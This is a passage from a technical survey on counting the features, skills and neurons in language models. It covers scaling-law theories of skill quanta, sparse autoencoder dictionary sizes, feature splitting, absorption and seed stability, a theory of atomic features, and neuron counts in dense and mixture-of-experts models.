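One can also reason about the tail from how models improve with size. A model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power law, although particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both facts by proposing that what a model learns comes in indivisible units called quanta. Each quantum is a computational module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill, so counting quanta is closer to counting mechanisms than to counting features.

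Their theory assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that models learn the most useful skills first. It also assumes that the frequency with which text calls for the $k$th skill follows a power law:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the frequencies add up to one, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly they fall. Suppose that predicting each token takes exactly one skill, and that the average loss on such tokens is $b$ before the model learns the skill and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has the loss

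$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of all uses that require skills the model has not learned. The excess loss above $a$ is proportional to that share, and so to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns about $N/C$ skills. The excess loss then falls with model size as $N^{-\alpha}$, so researchers can estimate $\alpha$ by comparing models of different sizes. When $\alpha$ is small, the tail is very long. At $\alpha = 0.08$, a model must learn about 5,800 times as many skills to halve the excess loss.

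The theory also offers two ways to estimate how many skills a particular model has, though each needs a constant that the theory doesn't supply. The first is to divide the number of parameters by $C$. A model with a trillion parameters would have a billion skills if each took 1,000 parameters, but only 10 million if each took 100,000.

The second starts from the training data. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network can learn a skill only after training on some minimum number of examples of it, $\tau$. The rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens of text is then the one for which $D p_n = \tau$. With 15 trillion tokens and $\alpha = 0.08$, for example, the model would learn about 29 million skills if each needed 10,000 examples, 240 million if each needed 1,000, and 2.1 billion if each needed 100. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits by making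 the number of skills depend jointly on the model's size and the amount of unique text, because repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory's proposed mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law if the data have the right structure, but this experiment doesn't test whether language has that structure.

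### Searching for the skills of a language model

To study language, the same researchers used Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes. Across the six smaller models, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh and largest model because it did not fit the trend. If the theory holds, the frequencies of Pythia's skills should fall as $k^{-1.083}$.

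They looked for the skills themselves by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (19 million parameters, excluding embeddings) predicted confidently and correctly. They measured the similarity of every pair of gradients and used a standard algorithm to cluster the tokens.

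Many but not all of the 400 clusters corresponded to a coherent skill. One contained cases where the model had to continue a numerical sequence, though the number to predict differed from case to case. Most of the others each contained predictions of a single token, usually for a common reason.

The researchers then repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and measured how cluster size fell with rank. Between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters, the slope was about -1.24, compared with the predicted -1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

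This method can't supply the total either. Researchers choose the number of clusters, much as they choose the size of a dictionary, and a sample of 10,000 tokens will probably miss any skill the model uses once in a million. The clustering also assumes that each token needs only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call unrealistic. In Pythia, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. That could mean that many skills contribute to each prediction, or that learning is gradual and there are no discrete skills to count. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

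*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the clusters often fail to match interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from partly trained language models, which learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. A model may therefore learn skills in an order that depends on their prerequisites as well as their frequency. A power law in the loss also does not prove that there is an underlying list of skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from the statistics of language, including the way new words keep appearing as a text gets longer.

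### Competing skills and clusters in the data

Two revisions of the theory change what it implies about the total. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how skills compete during training by training a small network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If the network had learned them independently, the rarer task should have taken about ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, because the network began to learn it rapidly as soon as it had learned the more common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect. Their explanation is that common optimizers rescale the gradient for each weight, so the more frequent skill dominates almost every step until the network has learned it, and then the next skill takes over.

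In the simplest version of their account, the time needed to learn $n$ skills is proportional to $n$, rather than to $n^{\alpha+1}$ as in the original theory. A model trained for a given time may therefore have more rare skills than the original theory predicts.

Liu and colleagues also simulated networks with more skills than dimensions, so that learning one skill could disturb another. When the skill frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly ($\alpha = 0$), loss fell as a power law in the number of dimensions, with an exponent of about 0.34. This happens to match a well-known measurement for large language models, whereas the original theory predicts an exponent of zero. If interference between skills matters this much in real models, researchers can't read $\alpha$ directly off a scaling law.

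The other revision proposes an origin for the power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighboring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both, and each connected cluster corresponds to one skill. Brill treats the links as random and uses percolation theory, the study of how random links form clusters, to calculate the cluster sizes. At a critical density of links, the $k$th largest cluster has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$, so $\alpha = 1$.

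Above that density, a single cluster dominates. A larger model then improves by approximating one function more finely, and there is no long list of skills to count. Brill thinks that language, with its many different subjects and tasks, is more likely to lie below the critical density, where separate skills exist. However, the tests used only simulated clusters, not text. Measured exponents for language models are also well below 1, though Brill notes that a model's effective capacity may grow more slowly than its parameter count. Under one conjecture about that relationship, $\alpha = 1$ would be measured as about 0.39. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) extends the picture to features and allows clusters to contain smaller clusters at ever finer levels, so the count would depend on the level at which one stops.

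*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts Brill's mathematics to SAEs. If every feature is either present or absent, the best use of $n$ latents is to represent the $n$ most common features, which fits the threshold in the Sonnet experiment. But some features may vary continuously, like a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each responding to a smaller arc, instead of using them for rarer features. In a simulation with one such feature among many simple ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

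If real SAEs behave like this, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens could require far more than a billion latents. The researchers could not establish whether real SAEs do. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that also varied in strength, as real features seem to, the SAEs generally stopped at about two latents per feature dimension. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

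### What the 12 million most common items would cover

Suppose the 12 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary exactly matched the model's 12 million most common items. This is generous to the dictionary, but it lets us calculate what share of all uses those items would account for under different assumptions about the tail.

First, suppose there are a billion types of item and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The coverage weighted by use is

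$$C_{\text{use}} = \frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000}}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}} \approx \frac{16.9}{21.3} \approx 79\%$$

The total must be finite here, because the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so infinitely many such frequencies could not add up to one.

Now suppose that the frequencies follow the skill model with $\alpha = 0.08$, close to the exponent for Pythia, and that the sequence of skills never ends. The frequencies fall slightly faster than under Zipf's law, which is enough for them to have a finite sum. The coverage is

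$$C_{\text{use}} \approx 1 - \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} = 1 - \frac{0.271}{1.047} \approx 74\%$$

The same formulas give the coverage for other numbers of items:

| Most common items found | Zipf's law, one billion types | Skill model, $\alpha = 0.08$, no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% | 68% |
| 12 million | 79% | 74% |
| 100 million | 89% | 78% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 82% |

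The two assumptions give similar results for the dictionary sizes researchers have tried, and diverge only for much larger ones. The small gap at 12 million does little to distinguish them, because Zipf's law with 4.4 billion types also gives 74%. A researcher who somehow measured 74% coverage could not tell whether the total was a few billion or unlimited. Coverage by item would be about 0.3% in the first case and zero in the second. Statistical estimators of unseen types use further information, such as how many items appear only once in a sample.

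An unlimited sequence describes the skills that text could call for, but a real model has finitely many parameters and can have learned only some of them. If it had learned the billion most common skills, the top 12 million would account for about 91% of the times it used a learned skill.

The results for the skill model also depend heavily on $\alpha$. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath note that published scaling laws for language models have exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. If these are values of $\alpha$, the 12 million most common items cover 69% and 99.7% of uses, respectively. The gradient clusters' slope of -1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2, is consistent with coverage anywhere from 49% to 99.9%. With Brill's $\alpha = 1$, about one use in 20 million would fall outside these 12 million items.

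Measurements of real latents give a different result again. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th, frequency fell with slopes of -0.74 and -0.57. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ about -0.26 and -0.43. Frequencies cannot keep falling this slowly forever, so either the number of features is finite or the curve becomes steeper further down. If a billion features followed these slopes, the 12 million most common would cover only 31% or 15% of uses. But the slopes are weak evidence about features a thousand times further down the ranking, because they come from fairly common latents in dictionaries with 16,000 and 32,000 entries, and those latents may not match features one to one.

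## Whether larger dictionaries find new features or divide old ones

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, which resemble nothing in the smallest. The earthquake latents look like new features, while the eleven San Francisco latents may be one feature divided into narrower ones. A count of live latents includes both kinds without distinguishing them, and so does any extrapolation from that count to a billion features.

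When a larger dictionary divides an old feature into several, researchers call it feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their one-layer transformer. A larger dictionary replaced a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, with separate latents for its letters, its digits and base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

When a larger dictionary splits a latent into narrower ones, the effect on the total count depends on which latents match the model's own features. If the narrow ones do, the small dictionary blurred several features together because it had no room for them, and the largest dictionary gives the best count. But the model may instead have a modest number of general features, with the narrow latents being compounds of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this second possibility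 with colored shapes. A model that represents three colors and three shapes has six features and uses two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one per colored shape, needs only one active latent, so a training loss that rewards sparsity favors it. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, the same substitution would turn 200 features into 10,000 latents.

### Stitching dictionaries together

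Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained at the same point in the same model. Adding a latent should reduce the reconstruction error if the smaller SAE lacks what the latent represents, and increase it if the smaller SAE already has it, because the combined SAE then represents the same thing twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers first sorted the latents by direction. They matched each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar one in the smaller SAE, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They classed a latent as novel if its highest similarity was below 0.7, and otherwise as a "reconstruction latent", which mostly re-describes what the smaller SAE already captures.

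An earlier account of the same work, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for two SAEs in the middle of GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents:

| Effect of adding one latent to the smaller SAE | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error fell | 628 | 281 |
| Error rose | 29 | 598 |

By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel, or 43% (the post's own summary says about 35%). One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE responds to words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. The test is better at confirming new information than at ruling it out, because 32% of the supposedly redundant latents also reduced the error.

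Bussmann and Leask went on to build a combined dictionary. They started with the 768 latents, went through the larger SAEs in order of size, and added only those latents whose similarity to everything already collected was below 0.7. The running totals allow a rough separation of discovery from division:

| Largest SAE included | Distinct latents collected | Collected, as a share of that SAE's size |
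|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,425 | 93% |
| 12,288 | 10,485 | 85% |
| 49,152 | about 40,000 | about 82% |

Between the last two rows, the largest dictionary gained about 37,000 entries and the collection gained about 30,000. By this measure, roughly four-fifths of the added entries were new.

That probably overstates how many latents are new. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a fragment of an old latent counts as new if its direction differs from the original by more than that. The researchers call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs on the larger Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries and the model here are also small. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries only divide features that smaller ones have already found.

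### Latents made of other latents

Some of the reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. This would make sense if they were compounds of simpler features, but splitting doesn't explain it. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, which they called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304.

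The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts representing science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The parts pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the large dictionary's entries are often combinations of a small dictionary's entries.

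The 2,304 parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions of the 49,152 latents. If the latents were merely combinations of those parts, a count based on the large dictionary would be 21 times too high. The count could also keep rising almost without limit, because 2,304 parts taken four at a time give more than a trillion combinations. Some of the unexplained variance may be error, and some may be specific to a concept such as Einstein. If a direction is partly "scientist", partly "German" and partly something found nowhere else, the model may well have an Einstein feature as well as the general ones.

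Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They are unsure whether such a list exists. Their evidence comes from two models and does not include very large SAEs.

### Absorption

Ordinary splitting is visible because each piece has a clear meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a variety that is easy to miss. In a 16,000-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent appears to represent words that start with S. It activates on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activates instead.

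The model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but the "short" latent has absorbed the general latent's role in doing so. The researchers had found the direction that carries this information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activations. The "short" latent points only slightly along that direction, with about a fifth of the general latent's similarity to it. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the general latent normally is on its own words, so it contributes about as much in that direction. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they first removed the latent's S component and then switched off what remained, there was no significant effect.

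The cause is the reward for sparsity. "Short" always comes with "starts with S", so an SAE can fold both into one latent and activate one instead of two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, work out the saving. Suppose the general feature has strength $a$, the specific one has strength $b$, and their directions are perpendicular. The usual penalty adds up the active latents' strengths, so the two arrangements cost

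$$a + b \quad \text{for two latents}, \qquad \sqrt{a^2+b^2} \quad \text{for one merged latent}$$

If two orthogonal features have strengths of 3 and 4, separate latents have a total activation of 7, while a single merged latent has an activation of 5 and reconstructs the input equally well. Limiting the number of active latents also encourages merging, because it frees a latent to represent something else.

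Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

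Absorption makes a count harder to interpret even when it leaves the number of latents unchanged. One general latent represents "starts with S", but other latents cover an unknown number of exceptions. The general latent therefore fires less often than the feature occurs, which distorts the frequency rankings that researchers use to estimate the long tail.

Feature splitting and absorption come partly from the SAE's training objective rather than from the language model. Jin and colleagues added a penalty, computed across a batch of tokens instead of one token at a time, that discourages similar latents from sharing one concept. They report less splitting and absorption, with no loss of reconstruction quality. Two SAEs of equal size trained on the same model can therefore differ in how many distinct concepts their latents represent.

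### Training again with a different seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a "seed". If SAEs uncovered a fixed list of features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once by encoder pattern and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

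SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, but one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were approaching a complete list of features.

Many of the unshared latents were not obvious failures. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored well on an automated test. The most similar latent from the other seed responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Apparently, one training run can miss interpretable features that another run of the same size finds.

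Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. About 103,000 latents therefore appeared only once, and each SAE had about 21,000 more with a counterpart in at least one other. By this standard, the nine dictionaries of 33,000 entries contained at least 125,000 different latents, nearly four times as many as any one of them, which undermines a count based on a single dictionary. The finding also complicates the stitching results, since a "novel" latent in a larger SAE might have turned up in a second SAE of the smaller size. This problem is less serious for the GPT-2 dictionaries in those experiments because they used an older training method, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of the latents in such dictionaries recurred.

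In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that don't recur. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, again changing only the seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% reflects a different model, a dictionary an eighth of the size and a looser matching rule, so neither figure is a general rate.

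The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable share fell sharply, so stability seems to reflect something the language model has learned.

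The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because there were many equally good ways to divide the plane. The correct count in this artificial case is still 100, but in a real model, such a region might hold a definite number of features that SAEs cannot separate, or it might have no natural divisions to count.

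These results also depend on the type of SAE. An older type, trained with a penalty on total activity, had almost no unstable latents on GPT-2, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

### Features that vary continuously

The days of the week show how a region of a model's activations might have no natural number of features. Bussmann and Leask's smallest GPT-2 dictionary had one latent for weekdays. A dictionary with 49,152 entries had latents for individual days and some for several days at once. Other work found that the activations for the seven days form a cycle, which could be counted as one circular feature, two dimensions or seven positions. All three counts describe the same activations.

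Researchers call a feature whose possible values form a continuous shape, such as a circle or a sphere, a feature manifold. In the simulation by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, covering one manifold took up most of a very large dictionary. They also worked out when this should happen. They assume that each new latent goes wherever it reduces the loss most, and that feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as in the skill model. The loss that remains on a feature after it has received $n$ latents is

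$$L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. For a dictionary of $N$ latents, the number of features found, $D(N)$, then grows as

$$D(N) \propto N \;\;\text{if } \beta > \alpha, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\;\text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, each manifold soon has enough latents and the rest go to new features. If $\beta$ is smaller, the share of latents that represent new features shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows.

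To measure $\beta$, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial spheres. When every point was the same distance from the center, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ at about 0.05. If $\beta$ were the same for real features, a dictionary a thousand times larger would find only about 126 times as many features with $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 880 times as many with $\alpha = 0.07$. The shortfall therefore depends heavily on how long the tail is.

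The same researchers found two latents per dimension for features that also vary in strength. At that rate, a circle, which spans two dimensions, would take about four latents, so it would inflate a count of features only modestly.

In real SAEs, latents that cover one small manifold should have neighbors pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found few such cases in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbor at a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbors were dead. The image network Inception-v1 had noticeably more near-parallel latents, though these could simply be duplicates. For language models, the evidence so far suggests that manifolds do not take up most of the dictionary.

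### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that a fixed list of features could exist even though splitting, absorption and seed dependence all seem to count against it. They argue that SAEs too small to hold the whole list would behave much as researchers have observed.

Their theory starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

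$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are $M$ directions of length one, and $z(x)$ gives the strength of each of the $M$ features. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

$$\lVert A v\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

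This guarantees that two different sparse descriptions never produce the same vector, because their difference has at most $2K$ nonzero entries and, under the condition, $A$ cannot map such a difference to zero. If the postulate is true of a layer, $M$ is the number of features in that layer.

The postulate alone does not exclude a different dictionary that describes the same vectors equally well. The first theorem deals with such rivals. It says that a rival dictionary that also describes every $f(x)$ exactly must be the same dictionary in a different order, if it meets any of these conditions:

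- it has the same number of entries and the same limit on active features;
- it has a lower limit on active features;
- it has fewer entries and a limit below $2K$.

A smaller dictionary can therefore exist only if some inputs need at least twice as many active features. A dictionary of any size needs at least $K$ active features.

The theorem requires the features to be "rich". For every set of $K$ features, there must be inputs on which exactly those features are active, and their strengths must vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. This excludes some of the cases that motivated compounds. Colored shapes break the condition because no shape is both entirely red and entirely blue. "Short" and "starts with S" break it because the first never occurs without the second. No language model could meet the condition literally, since a finite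 vocabulary and a limited context length allow only finitely many inputs. The theorem is best read as describing an ideal case. It shows that a unique list can follow from sparsity and varied inputs, but not that any real model has one.

### Common features first

The second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small, which is the practical situation. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ entries, fewer than $M$, and allows the right number of active features. Suppose also that training gets its error within a constant factor of the best possible. With the features numbered from most to least common and $p_i$ as the probability that feature $i$ is active, the dictionary recovers every feature for which

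$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of everything beyond the $m$ most common features. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and more features qualify, starting with the commonest. The researchers call this the recovery principle. It requires well-behaved data, in which any feature sometimes appears without any given other one.

A small dictionary would not simply fill up with compounds. Suppose someone with a very limited vocabulary often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would be handy, but to describe a tree on its own, they would need that word and another meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more room and handle every case.

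The guarantee is weak when feature frequencies have a long tail. If frequencies fall as $i^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1, it covers on the order of $m^{1-1/s}$ features. For a million entries and $s = 1.5$, that is about 100, ignoring constants. At $s = 1.083$, the value the skill model implies for Pythia, it is about 3. The researchers recovered a much larger share in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible. For now, the evidence that real dictionaries recover many features this way is experimental.

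A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, where a general "parent" feature is active whenever one of its more specific "children" is. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. With only one latent available for these features, an SAE learns a blend that responds to all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately. Splitting would then be a middle stage, and a large enough dictionary should recover the parent feature.

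### The tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and software can compare these vectors to find related texts. They trained SAEs on the vectors for 90 million texts, doubling the dictionary size from one SAE to the next, from 512 entries to 131,072.

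If larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones, latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match, at a similarity of 0.7, in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by when they were active instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. With simple clustering, by contrast, every cluster got smaller as the number of clusters rose.

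SAEs trained on different texts should also learn similar directions for whatever the texts have in common. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia datasets and one that contained none of them. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. They used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, as a baseline. Its match rate was mostly close to 0% and never above 15%, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain the SAEs' matches.

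For hierarchies, they used the opening letters of words, places and biological species. Average recovery was best at 65,000 or 131,000 entries at every level, from the most general to the most specific. The letter "a" shows a parent vanishing and coming back. The table gives the share of words with each opening that activated the dictionary's broadest "a" latent:

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
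|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced a more general latent. The largest dictionary contained both the specific latents and the general one.

The dip also depends on how many latents can be active at once. The researchers allowed 32 active latents in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest, and the dip disappeared when they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That fits the arithmetic of absorption, but it also means that the return of lost parents is weaker evidence about dictionary size than it first appears. The persistence result does not have this problem, because they reproduced it with the limit fixed at 128.

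### From embedding models to frontier models

The tests cover final embeddings, and Peng and colleagues name the residual streams of language models as a natural next step. An embedding summarizes a finished text for comparison with others, whereas a residual stream carries one vector per token. That vector includes intermediate computations and information for predicting the next word, as well as the meaning of the preceding text. Features for these computations and predictions may not be as sparse or as independent as features for topics and places.

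Evidence from language models is mixed. In both seed studies, common latents recurred more often than rare ones, as the theory predicts, although Paulo and Belrose also found many frequent latents with no counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues' large stable group also fits the theory. The 30% overlap in Llama is harder to reconcile with the theory but doesn't refute it, because the theorem guarantees only the most common features and assumes the right number of active latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found that changing the training dataset altered the set of latents more than anything else it varied, including the seed. The theory allows for some of this, since different texts make different features common.

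The dictionary size needed for general features to return is also uncertain. In the embedding models, parent features had returned by 131,000 entries. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption became more common between 16,000 and 65,000 entries in Gemma 2 2B, which could be the middle stage of the same pattern or a trend that never reverses. In Sonnet, the San Francisco feature was still split into narrower ones at about 12 million live latents. Peng and colleagues attribute this to too strong a sparsity penalty on those SAEs. If they are wrong, a frontier model may need a dictionary far larger than anyone has trained before its general features return.

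The theory also gives no information about the size of $M$. The persistence test identifies about 2,900 stable directions in each embedding model, a minimum far below any serious estimate of the total. Comparing the largest dictionaries for the two models gives a higher minimum. About 11,000 of their 131,072 latents matched across models at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. Two separately built models are unlikely to share that many by accident, so these latents are good candidates for features that don't depend on how a particular SAE divided them. The other 80 to 90% could be features that only one model has, features that only one SAE found, or compounds.

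Researchers could run the persistence test on a language model with existing tools such as the Gemma Scope 2 suite, which has dictionaries of several sizes for the same model. If the theory is right, an SAE for Sonnet that allowed more active latents per token should again have a single latent for San Francisco, alongside separate ones for the bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio.

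## Counting neurons, weight components or circuits instead

Counting neurons requires no training or text samples. An open model's published configuration lists the number and size of its layers, which multiply to give an exact total. How useful that total is depends on how much each neuron does, which researchers disagreed about sharply in 2026.

### How many neurons a model has

A dense model runs all of its MLP neurons on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is dense and has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each:

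$$32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$$

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each layer's MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, has 40 layers. Each layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token, and every expert has 512 neurons:

$$40 \times (256 + 1) \times 512 = 5{,}263{,}360$$

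The router picks eight experts per layer, so only about 184,000 of the 5.3 million neurons run on any one token.

The largest open models have more layers and wider experts. For example, a model with 60 layers of 257 experts, each with 2,048 neurons, would have 31.6 million neurons in the whole network. By comparison, the largest Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live latents for a single point in the network, and the lowest guesses for the number of features are around a billion.

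Even an exact count depends on the choice of unit. In these models, a neuron multiplies a gate by a second value that can be positive or negative, so it pushes the residual stream in opposite directions on different tokens. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles, which doubles the total to 10.5 million for the Qwen model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) instead proposes treating a whole expert as one module, which gives 10,280 units for the same model. It reports that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the router gives each expert a related set of tokens.

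### The case for one function per neuron

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons had proved hard to interpret. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron was rated 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which a language model wrote explanations of neurons. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

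Cammarata now reports very different figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles. If those shares held for all of them, the model would have about 3.4 million neuron-level jobs, plus roughly 100,000 unexplained poles. This assumes that both poles of every neuron do something, which may not be true.

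The share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations gives it more jobs. Cammarata argues that most such mixtures arise by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated.

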